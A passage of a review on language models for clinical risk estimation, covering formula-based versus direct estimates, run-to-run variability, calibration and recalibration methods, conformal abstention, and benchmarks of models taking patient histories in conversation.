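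For the 20 notes where SCORE2 applied, the researchers then used the formula to calculate risk from the facts each model had extracted. Agreement with the panel rose from a range of 0.15 to 0.61 to a range of 0.85 to 0.90. Part of this gain follows from the study's design, because the panel's correct answers also depended on careful use of SCORE2. The gain shows that the models had extracted the right facts, but not that the recalculated risks predict heart attacks any better. Real letters are longer and messier than these notes, which may be why the models in Berlin needed expert instructions as well as a calculator.

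A formula helps less when the facts themselves require judgement. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, to assess suicide risk in 100 chats from a German crisis line for young people. The model answered yes or no to 16 questions, such as whether the person had a suicide plan, and the researchers added up the points on an established nursing scale. Four trained counsellors rated the same chats, and by their majority ratings, 25 chats fell into each of four risk levels.

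The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5. For moderate risk, it was 0.44 without examples in the prompt and 0.54 with a few. Errors at the top of the scale are more dangerous. Without examples, the system recognised only 6% of the very-high-risk chats and rated about half of the chats above low risk as low risk. It found 4% of suicide plans, an item worth triple points. With a few examples, it recognised 31% of the very-high-risk chats, which is still far too low for a crisis service.

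The model may not have caused all of the errors. For each question it received only five excerpts of about 500 tokens, chosen by a search program, while half of the young people at very high risk had sent 370 messages or more. The excerpts may sometimes have left out the plan. A newer model that reads the whole chat could do much better. The study also compared the model only with experts, and did not follow up what happened to the young people. The scale counts known risk factors and does not give the probability of suicide.

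Predictions of hospital readmission can be checked against what happened to patients. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots details from the discharge notes of 300 patients in MIMIC-IV and asked them, without giving examples, to rate each patient's risk of readmission as low, medium or high. ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 were right for 33% to 41% of patients. OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, were right for 71% and 73%. All five were better at naming the main diagnosis, which they got right for 79% to 90% of patients.

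However, the researchers defined the outcome unusually. They counted each patient's admissions over the whole period of the database, with no fixed time limit, and called the count low if it was at or below the 25th percentile. Half of the patients had only one admission, so that half counted as low risk. A program that always answered "low" would have been right for 50% of patients, more often than three of the five chatbots. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was only 0.32 to 0.42 when averaged over the three categories. The two reasoning models gave more than 70% correct answers, so such a low average suggests that they did very badly in at least one category.

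### The same patient, a different answer

A model can give different answers about the same patient, so a test that runs each case once will miss many dangerous answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, asked six models about 54 difficult emergency cases, three times each and at least a day apart. Doctors judged 44 of the 972 answers dangerous. These came from 34 combinations of case and model, 31 of which produced a dangerous answer in only one or two of the three runs. A single run would have found about 15 of the 34 combinations on average.

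One patient seemed to be having a stroke but had a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro recognised the danger in two runs, but in the third both recommended anti-clotting drugs, which could have killed him. The study covered diagnosis and treatment, not risk scores. The readmission study ran each prompt only once, and the European heart study ran each note once per language, so neither could show whether answers varied between runs. An early study of risk scores, *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (Heston and Lewis, 2024), also found inconsistency. ChatGPT-4 gave a different score from the standard tools in 45% to 48% of simulated cases.

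Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, but that doesn't make the answers correct. At temperature zero and without examples, the suicide-risk system was perfectly consistent across 30 runs about which chats were at very high risk, because it almost never assigned that level.

The wording of a patient's description can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient descriptions to sound more emotional or more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Five models and ten physicians decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of decisions and the physicians in 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points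 when the descriptions were more emotional. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewording often made this worse.

A rewrite could accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of physicians gave the same answer to both versions. The models' accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. This comparison somewhat favors the physicians, because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' majority answer didn't change, and used that majority's answers to the original versions as the correct ones. But the models' losses are real, and they matter for a chatbot because frightened patients write differently from calm ones.

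Irrelevant details may have a similar effect. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models for the hospitalisation risk of 50 invented psychiatric patients. They then added facts such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. In one explanation, a driving licence raised the risk because it was a "potential barrier to accessing care". Average scores shifted most after the first five facts, but the researchers counted movement in either direction, so some of that shift would have appeared even if they had run the same prompt again. Better evidence is that the shift kept growing as they added more facts in 8 of 16 combinations of model and prompt style, by the study's own corrected threshold for significance. This happened in all four combinations for GPT-4o mini and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A few of the supposedly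 irrelevant facts, such as exercise and relationship status, may also be relevant to mental health.

In few-shot prompting, accuracy also varies with the choice and order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering the same examples changed accuracy almost as much as replacing them, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points in each case. The tasks were not medical, and most of the models were small. In medicine, *SMMILE* (2025) found that models' answers to questions about images depended on whether the most relevant example came last. *Delta-KNN* (2025) reports that in detecting Alzheimer's disease, most ways of choosing a single example gave much worse results than using no example. Developers who add examples therefore have to test the exact set and order they will use.

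Extraction also varies between runs, though less. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, repeated runs agreed on 95% to 97% of 408 labels that a model had assigned to patients' cases. When a formula calculates the risk, a reviewer can at least see which item changed and look it up in the record.

### Which design suits which condition

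Where a validated formula exists and the facts it needs are available, the evidence favours having the language model extract those facts and using the formula to calculate the risk. Validated formulas have also been checked against real patient outcomes. For example, the HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes a Dutch trial with 3,648 patients in which 2.0% of those with a low HEART score (3 or less) had a major cardiac event within six weeks. None of the language models' own estimates in these studies is supported by comparable evidence.

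Missing facts are the main obstacle to calculating a risk. *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification* compared physicians' records with a computer questionnaire that 1,000 patients with chest pain filled in themselves. A complete HEART score could be calculated for 67% of patients from the questionnaire and for none from the records. A chatbot that asks the right questions could therefore collect much of what records lack. But it cannot calculate a HEART score for a person at home, who has neither an ECG nor a troponin result.

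Somebody also has to choose the formula, and the choice can change the result. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* used patients' own answers to calculate several chest-pain scores for 528 people. Compared with standard care, some scores moved up to 16.9% of patients into the low-risk group, while another, T-MACS, would have raised admissions by 17.2%. If the model makes the choice, it can choose wrongly. In the European heart study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to apply SCORE2 in 55% of the cases where it was appropriate, although GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 made no such mistakes.

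Estimation is the only way to get a number where no validated formula exists, as in the first weeks of an epidemic, for many rare diseases, and for patients outside the ages or conditions a formula covers. The model can also use details that a formula ignores, such as a child's blue lips. But without a validated formula, there is no established score to check the estimate against, and agreement with a panel of experts would show only that the estimate matches their opinion. A developer needs to follow patients and record their outcomes before offering the number to anyone. Until then, the model can still collect the facts and pass them to a clinician without stating a risk.

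## Checking whether the probabilities and the confidence can be trusted

Developers can check a language model's numbers against what later happened to the patients. The model may give both a patient's risk, such as a 20% chance of dying in hospital, and its confidence that its answer is right. Someone who reads "20% risk, 90% confidence" can easily confuse the two.

A useful confidence score would depend on how much information the model had. Suppose two patients both have a stated risk of 20%, but the first has a full set of test results and the second has given only an age and one symptom. One more test result would barely change the first patient's risk, but it could move the second patient's risk to 2% or 60%. Confidence is also harder to check than risk. If a patient with a stated risk of 20% survives, that outcome doesn't make the 20% right or wrong. Researchers can count errors only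 after they choose a threshold that turns each risk into a yes-or-no prediction.

### Stated risk against observed risk

The Brier score measures how far stated risks are from what happened. If $p_i$ is the stated risk of patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, then for $n$ patients

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The predictions for the invented group of 100 patients, 10 of whom have the outcome, have a Brier score of 0.112. A system that gave every patient a risk of 10% would score better, at 0.09, even though it could not distinguish between patients. The AUC of 0.79 does not show this.

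Two further numbers describe what is wrong with the risks. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) gives the usual model, in which $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{logit}(\text{observed risk}) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(\text{stated risk})$$

The calibration slope, $\beta$, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, patients told 5% and 95% actually have risks of about 19% and 81%. The calibration intercept, $\alpha$, should be 0, and a negative value means the stated risks are too high overall. Statisticians often fit the intercept with the slope held at 1. In the invented group, this gives an intercept of −1.35, which can be corrected by multiplying every patient's odds by $e^{-1.35}$, or 0.26.

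| Stated risk | Patients | Observed risk | Stated risk after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 2% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 20 | 30% | 28% |

This one correction brings the risks close to the observed frequencies and lowers the Brier score to 0.079, while the AUC stays at 0.79.

Calibration errors affect who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British scores for ten-year heart risk, previously tested on 2 million patients. The scores had almost equal AUCs (0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham). But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at a threshold of 20% it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110.

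### Good ranking from ten patients, but poor probabilities

A language model should have its greatest advantage over conventional methods at a hospital with records of only a few dozen patients. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested this on three sets of patient data. Both work at a company, TinyPred, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.

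| Task | Patients | With the outcome | Facts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days from sepsis | 1,205 | 191 (16%) | 20 |
| Spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes | 462 | 258 (56%) | 8 |
| Which of two types of acute leukaemia | 584 | 72 (12%) | 10 |

Only the sepsis task predicts a future event. The other two identify something that the patient already has.

The researchers put 10, 20 or 50 solved cases into the prompt, added a new patient, and asked GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B to name the outcome. They used the probability the model assigned to its answer as its risk estimate. They tested each set-up on 400 other patients and repeated the test with nine different sets of solved cases. For comparison, they trained five conventional methods on the same cases. All three datasets came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

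With 10 solved cases, the language models reached AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94, about what the conventional methods reached with 50. They were significantly better than every conventional method on all three tasks when both had 10 cases, and on the sepsis and stomach cancer tasks when both had 20. Their results also depended much less on which patients served as examples. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes and rescaled the values, because it had come from medical knowledge in the training text, which conventional methods do not have.

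The probabilities were much worse than the ranking. Nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, and the Brier scores were very poor. If the model gives a 1% risk of death and the patient dies, the squared error is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

Bigan and Dufour then recalibrated the probabilities, using the same 10 to 50 patients. They left out one patient at a time, had the model predict that patient from the rest, and fitted a correction to the results. A group of 10 sepsis patients may include only one death, and leaving out that patient removes every example of the outcome. In such cases, the researchers entered a probability of 0.5. After the best correction, the average calibration curve over the nine sets was reasonable, but the individual curves varied widely. A hospital has only one set of patients, so it would get one of those curves. It could not tell whether the curve was good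 without more patients to test on, and the researchers had another 400.

The comparison of probabilities also favours the language models because, as Bigan and Dufour acknowledge, they did not recalibrate the conventional methods. They also gave cases and non-cases equal total weight in logistic regression and two of the other methods, which inflates the predicted risk of a rare outcome. The study is good evidence that language models rank patients well from very few examples, but it does not show whether they give better probabilities than a conventional method recalibrated in the same way.

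### A confidence score that hardly changes when the model is wrong

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, asked GPT-5.5 Thinking for a risk and a confidence score. Their patients were in intensive care after an artery had burst and bled around the brain. Such patients can lose blood supply to part of the brain days later, and 60 of the 201 with a clear outcome did. The model and two intensive care specialists estimated this risk using data from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, and then from days 1, 3 and 5.

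The model's confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 when its prediction was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong, a lower error rate than for the rest. When the researchers repeated the question in new chats for 20 patients, the stated risks agreed almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but the confidence scores agreed only moderately (0.53).

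The risk estimates themselves were fairly well calibrated. The slopes were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97 at the three time points, and the intercepts were −0.04, −0.24 and −0.35. At the last time point, a stated risk of 40% therefore corresponded to an actual risk of about 32%. The Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189, modestly better than the 0.21 from giving every patient the average risk. These figures are imprecise because there were only 60 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the day 1 slope runs from 0.44 to 1.18.

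Of the 60 patients who developed the complication, the model also rated fewer as low risk than the specialists did. The table shows the number for each assessor.

| Data available | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The model did not rank patients better than the specialists did. Its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.75, and theirs were between 0.71 and 0.76. It made fewer of these errors because it rated fewer patients as low risk. Among patients who did not develop the complication, it rated 31% as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Specialists could probably have made as few of these errors by rating as few patients as low risk, but this would have led to the same extra scans and monitoring. The last row also somewhat overstates every assessor's performance,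 because 16 of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication by day 5.

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training, on general exam questions. Accuracy improved by about 4 percentage points, but the expected calibration error rose by 13. The researchers then showed the chatbots a question with a proposed answer. Stated confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer was presented as the chatbot's own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's, although nobody has shown that this works for disease risks.

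A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy on medical questions but fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration.

### Whether examples raise accuracy or only confidence

Adding solved examples to the prompt can make a model more confident, which is dangerous if it does not also become more accurate. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and accuracy in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*. They gave eight models 1,269 short descriptions of epileptic seizures and asked how likely each of seven brain regions was to be the source. They knew the correct region because the patients had stopped having seizures after surgeons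 removed it. They calculated confidence from how strongly each answer favoured a few regions over the rest, rather than asking the models how confident they were.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy (median F1) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | +6.5% | +13.8% |
| Examples with a specialist's reasoning | +9.5% | +21% |
| Five answers, keeping the most typical | +10.0% | +35.3% |

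Examples raised both accuracy and confidence. Brier scores also improved, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. Most of the accuracy gain came from the weaker models. GPT-4 scored 52.3 without examples and only 53.4 with the most elaborate method. The task was to locate a known disease, so the study cannot show whether examples affect risk estimates in the same way.

Examples can also change which mistakes a model makes. In the suicide-risk study by Thomas and colleagues, a few examples cut the share of higher-risk chats that the system rated as low risk from about half to 8%, but the system then recognised only about half of the low-risk chats. Its balanced accuracy for the low-risk category hardly changed, so the examples had mainly made it more cautious. That is an improvement for a crisis service, but it doesn't show that the system got better at telling the chats apart.

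### Correcting for the wrong base rate

A model that learns from equal numbers of cases and non-cases, like the COVID-19 models that Roshani and colleagues fine-tuned, may treat 50% as the normal rate. If it does, and if severe and mild cases otherwise look the same in the new setting, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

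Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the prevalence among the examples and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the prevalence among the people the system will assess. When $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is 50%, the corresponding odds are 1, so the correction multiplies the predicted odds by 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, for the children in the emergency department. For children at home, if 2% become severely ill, it multiplies the predicted odds by 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02.

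| Risk stated by a model that assumes 50% | Corrected to 28% | Corrected to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 28% | 2% |
| 80% | 61% | 8% |
| 95% | 88% | 28% |

A child at home with a stated risk of 80% would really have a risk of about 8%. That may still justify calling a doctor, but the original figure would have frightened the parents needlessly.

The formula is safe only if the model has learned how common the outcome is in its examples. The fine-tuned COVID-19 models may not have done so. To catch 80% of severe cases, the best of them needed thresholds between 0.12 and 0.24, which are low for models that have learned that half of all children become severely ill. Lowering their risk estimates further could falsely reassure more families.

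Adjusting for a difference in prevalence can even move a model's risks in the wrong direction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients with a prevalence of 31% and tested in Innsbruck, where the prevalence was 44%. The formula would raise every patient's odds by 75%, but the model's risks in Innsbruck were already too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63).

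A zero-shot model is given no examples, so there is no known old prevalence to put into the formula. Developers have to compare the model's average stated risk with the local outcome rate and adjust the intercept until the two match. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* describes this adjustment for a conventional model at two Kenyan hospitals. The adjustment corrects the overall level of the risks but cannot correct a slope that is too low.

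### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

The simplest remedies use only the model's own output. One is to read the model's token probabilities instead of the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether the answers were right or wrong. The AUC, which measures how well each number separated right answers from wrong ones, was between 0.51 and 0.70 for stated confidence and between 0.70 and 0.87 for token probability. For GPT-4o, 98% of answers above the best threshold for token probability were correct, compared with 66% below it.

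Where developers can get token probabilities, they are therefore a better warning sign than stated confidence. But exam questions have one correct answer, and even a perfect forecaster would be uncertain about a patient's future. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that the probability of the next word is not the probability that the patient has the disease. The extreme values that Bigan and Dufour found are a clear example.

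The other remedy is to repeat the question and count the answers, which works with any chatbot but shows only how consistent the model is. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), leading models were still overconfident when confidence was measured this way, and smaller models were worse. In the brain-haemorrhage study, GPT-5.5's risk estimates differed by only about 4 percentage points between runs, yet they separated patients with and without the complication only moderately well.

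### Recalibrating on local patients

Recalibration uses data from patients with known outcomes to make the model's risk estimates more accurate. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt calibration, fits an intercept and a slope. Beta calibration fits three parameters, so it can correct high and low risks differently. Isotonic calibration fits a series of steps and assumes only that the actual risk never falls as the model's estimate rises. It can follow almost any pattern, but it needs more data and gives the same risk to some patients whom the model had ranked differently.

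The choice of calibration method matters with small samples. In Bigan and Dufour's study, Platt calibration pushed all the predicted risks into a narrow range. On the stomach cancer and leukaemia tasks, this made the net benefit lower than with no correction, even though the Brier score improved. Beta calibration gave the best overall results.

Checking the result requires more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 28% of patients have the outcome, a developer must follow about 700 patients to find 200 cases. If 2% have it, the developer must follow 10,000. With fewer patients, a developer can reasonably report only the calibration intercept and slope, but these can look perfect even when parts of the curve are wrong.

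Developers with more data can train the model itself to be less overconfident. *CURA* does this by penalising confident errors and pulling each patient's predicted risk towards the outcome rate among similar patients. For predictions of death within seven days, it cut the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015 and raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.89. But the method needs a large set of hospital notes with known outcomes. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies do not give to users of their chatbots.

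### Letting the system abstain

Sometimes the safest answer is that the system cannot tell, but language models seldom give that answer unprompted. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025), standard models scored at most 0.057 out of 1 for recognising that a diagnosis was uncertain, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 after fine-tuning for this purpose. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) points to a likely cause. If a test counts only correct answers, a model can raise its score by guessing but not by answering "I don't know".

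Conformal prediction provides a rule for when to abstain. The developer chooses a target, such as 90%, and takes a group of patients with known outcomes. The developer then looks at the probability the model gave to each patient's true outcome, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new patient, the system keeps every outcome whose probability meets the cut-off. It gives an answer if only "death" or only "survival" remains, and abstains if both do. As long as new patients resemble the earlier ones, the outcomes it keeps will include the true one for about 90% of patients.

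*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to GPT-4o. The model read notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure and answered 30 times whether each patient was at risk of dying in hospital. The researchers used half of 1,354 records to set the cut-off and the other half to test it. Overall, the outcomes the method kept included the true one for 90.4% of patients, in line with the method's guarantee. But the figure was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived, and the system abstained for 67% of patients.

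When the system gave a single answer, it was right less than 90% of the time. It always kept at least one outcome, so it failed only when it gave a single answer and that answer was wrong. It gave single answers for 32.9% of all patients and failed for 9.6%, so about 29% of its single answers were wrong. Nearly all of these errors were predictions of death for patients who survived.

The result would probably be worse in an ordinary hospital. The researchers balanced their data so that half of the patients had died, but the real death rate in this group was 19.3%. If the system's rates for each outcome stayed the same, it would include the true outcome in its answer for only about 85% of real patients, and only about 37% of those given the single answer "death" would die. Developers can avoid part of this problem by setting separate cut-offs for deaths and survivors, but each cut-off would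 then be based on fewer patients.

Developers also need to plan for what happens after the system abstains. A clinician can take over in a hospital, but a patient at home who is told that the system cannot assess their risk may take this as reassurance unless the system also says whom to contact and how soon.

| Remedy | Local outcome data needed |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, repeated sampling | None to get a number, but outcomes to find out what it means |
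| Intercept or base-rate correction | A reliable local outcome rate, and the rate that the model assumes |
| Logistic or beta recalibration | Patients with known outcomes; 10 to 50 gave unstable results |
| Isotonic recalibration | More than logistic recalibration, because the curve has no fixed shape |
| Conformal prediction | Patients with known outcomes, such as the 677 in the kidney failure study |

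A system that a hospital has recalibrated on 500 patients is no longer purely zero-shot, even if the model's prompt contains no examples, because it has learned from those patients' known outcomes. The fair comparison is with a conventional score that has learned from the same patients. The recalibration applies only to the model and prompt that produced the original risks. Ay and colleagues used ChatGPT through its website, which showed the name "GPT-5.5 Thinking" but no exact version, so a hospital working the same way might not notice that an update had made its recalibration obsolete. A recalibration fitted to complete hospital records may also fail in a chat where the patient has mentioned only half of the relevant facts.

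## Testing the conversation that collects the facts

In most tests of language models, someone has already taken the patient's history, picked out what matters and written it down. A chatbot has to do that work itself. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 1,000 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. With the whole case in front of it, GPT-6 Luna named the right disease, or at least the right kind of disease, in 83.9% of cases. When it started from a one-sentence referral and had to question a simulated patient and order tests, the figure was 47.4%.

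Three faults can cause such a loss. Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight since the morning. A chatbot might tell him that his risk is low before asking anything. It might ask ten questions about stress and diet but never ask whether the pain spreads to his arm. Or it might learn that the pain does spread, suspect his heart, and then drop the idea when he says it's probably heartburn. Developers need to know which fault a system has, because making a model wait for more answers won't help if it asks the wrong questions.

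### Answering too early

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied only the timing of models' answers by removing the need to ask questions. The researchers cut 1,035 written exam cases into pieces, such as the patient's age, main complaint and laboratory results, and gave each of 11 models the pieces one at a time. The test, MINT, has two versions. In one, the model receives the multiple-choice question first, and after each piece it can wait, answer or change its answer. In the other, the question comes after all the pieces.

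The table shows how GPT-5-mini did on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| What GPT-5-mini saw, and when it answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whole case at once | 95.5% |
| Question first, first answer | 76.5% |
| Question first, final answer | 94.8% |
| Question last | 95.0% |

The model had enough medical knowledge to get these cases right, but it lost 19 points by answering before it had the facts, despite instructions to wait until it had enough. Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, but this figure seems to describe GPT-5-mini alone, not all 11 models. Some models did far worse. Med42-70B, which was trained for medicine, answered 99.9% of the time after seeing only the question and the options, with no facts about the patient.

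GPT-5-mini later corrected most of its early mistakes. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20% of the MedQA cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. But a patient who reads in the second reply that he has probably pulled a muscle may close the app before he sees a correction. Patients also tend to open with the question they want answered, as in the question-first version. The first answer is therefore a better measure of safety than the final one for a system that talks to patients.

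A model that waits for more information can also fail to answer at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited longer than GPT-5-mini, and its first answers on MedQA were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 94.1% when it was given the whole case. However, in 21.7% of cases it never answered, even after the last piece of the case.

Laboratory results made GPT-5-mini answer sooner. The researchers moved the same results to the start, the middle or the end of cases with ten turns. When the results came at turn 2, the model gave its first answer immediately in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases. A likely reason for the effect is that laboratory results are among the most specific facts in a case. A positive blood culture, for example, fits far fewer diseases than tiredness does, so it can make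 one option look much more probable than the others. Exam cases also tend to give laboratory results near the end, just before the question, so a model trained on many of them may have learned to answer after them. The study did not test either explanation, but the first fits its finding that the effect was stronger for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests (88.0%) than for others (45.5%).

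Answering sooner did not make the first answers less accurate, though. Across all 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, about 77% of GPT-5-mini's first answers were right, regardless of where in the conversation the results appeared. Keeping such results for later turns, as Fang and colleagues advise, would have done little to improve the accuracy of first answers. It is also impractical when a patient starts the chat by pasting in a blood test.

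Newer models still stop before they have the facts. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, had models interview 345 simulated psychiatric patients, who revealed a fact only when a question asked for it. Each interview could last 20 turns. With GPT-5.6 Terra playing the patients, the results for three recent models were:

| Model | Average turns | Required evidence collected | Correct diagnosis |
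|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 69% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 67% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 73% | 73.9% |

"Required evidence" means the facts that the model's own diagnosis calls for, such as how long the symptoms have lasted and whether they interfere with daily life. Claude and Gemini diagnosed patients with about a third of this evidence missing, although they had more than half of their turns left. GPT-5.4 took about twice as many turns but collected only slightly more evidence, so its main problem was its choice of questions.

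### Asking the wrong questions

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives two example dialogues in which the patient has had a headache for three weeks. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and finds giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. The other suspects a tension headache and asks about stress, screen time, drinking enough water and family history. These questions are relevant to headaches, but none could have revealed that the first guess was wrong.

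Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a large scale in *MedRoundsQA*. They turned 1,387 exam-style cases into structured records and had 15 models diagnose each case twice, once from the record and once by questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower when the models had to question the patient. Kimi-K2.5, the best model, fell from 72.0% to 41.9%, and GPT-4o from 67.5% to 31.6%. An automatic judge rated 90% to 99% of the models' questions as relevant, but the questions brought out only 10% to 37% of the recorded facts.

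The models asked least about lifestyle and medical history, which risk scores need. In a sample of 300 cases, five models asked about at most 1.3% of the recorded lifestyle factors, such as smoking and alcohol, and at most 3.7% of the recorded history, such as earlier illnesses and medicines. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the method for matching questions to facts misses some matches. A model can often name a disease without information about smoking, but SCORE2, the European heart-risk formula, requires it.

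Longer conversations did not solve the problem. Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns for nearly all the models tested this way, because the extra questions were no more useful than the earlier ones. Three resident physicians who questioned the simulated patient about 60 difficult cases got 48% right in about 7 turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12. This comparison may be unfair to the models. The study graded difficulty by how much language models struggled with each case, so if the researchers used those grades to choose the 60 cases, they chose ones that were hard for models in particular. The comparison also left out Kimi-K2.5.

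Some of the lost accuracy comes from the scoring. The researchers examined 943 wrong consultations and found that the model hedged in 40% of them instead of committing to a diagnosis. The test counts an answer such as "appendicitis or gastroenteritis" as wrong, but for a risk assessor, two possible diseases with a probability for each could be a better answer than a single diagnosis. In 30% of the wrong consultations, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, which is a failure however the test is scored.

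Models can also overlook facts they already have. In one consultation, a 63-year-old smoker was tired and confused, and the notes given to the model listed his blood sodium as 110, below the normal minimum of about 135. The model asked about his symptoms and habits for all 20 turns, never focused on the sodium, and gave no diagnosis.

To separate questioning from reasoning, Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best of their seven models at this task, removed its diagnoses, and had the other models diagnose the patients from the transcripts. Five of the models show the range of results.

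| Model | Own questions | GLM's questions | Whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54.4% | – | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4% | 56.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5% | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6% | 48.0% | 57.9% |

Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled with no change to the model, so its own questions had been the main obstacle. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, so it had not stopped too soon, but it asked less useful questions than GLM did. Even with GLM's questions, GPT-6 Luna scored 28 points lower than it did when given the whole case.

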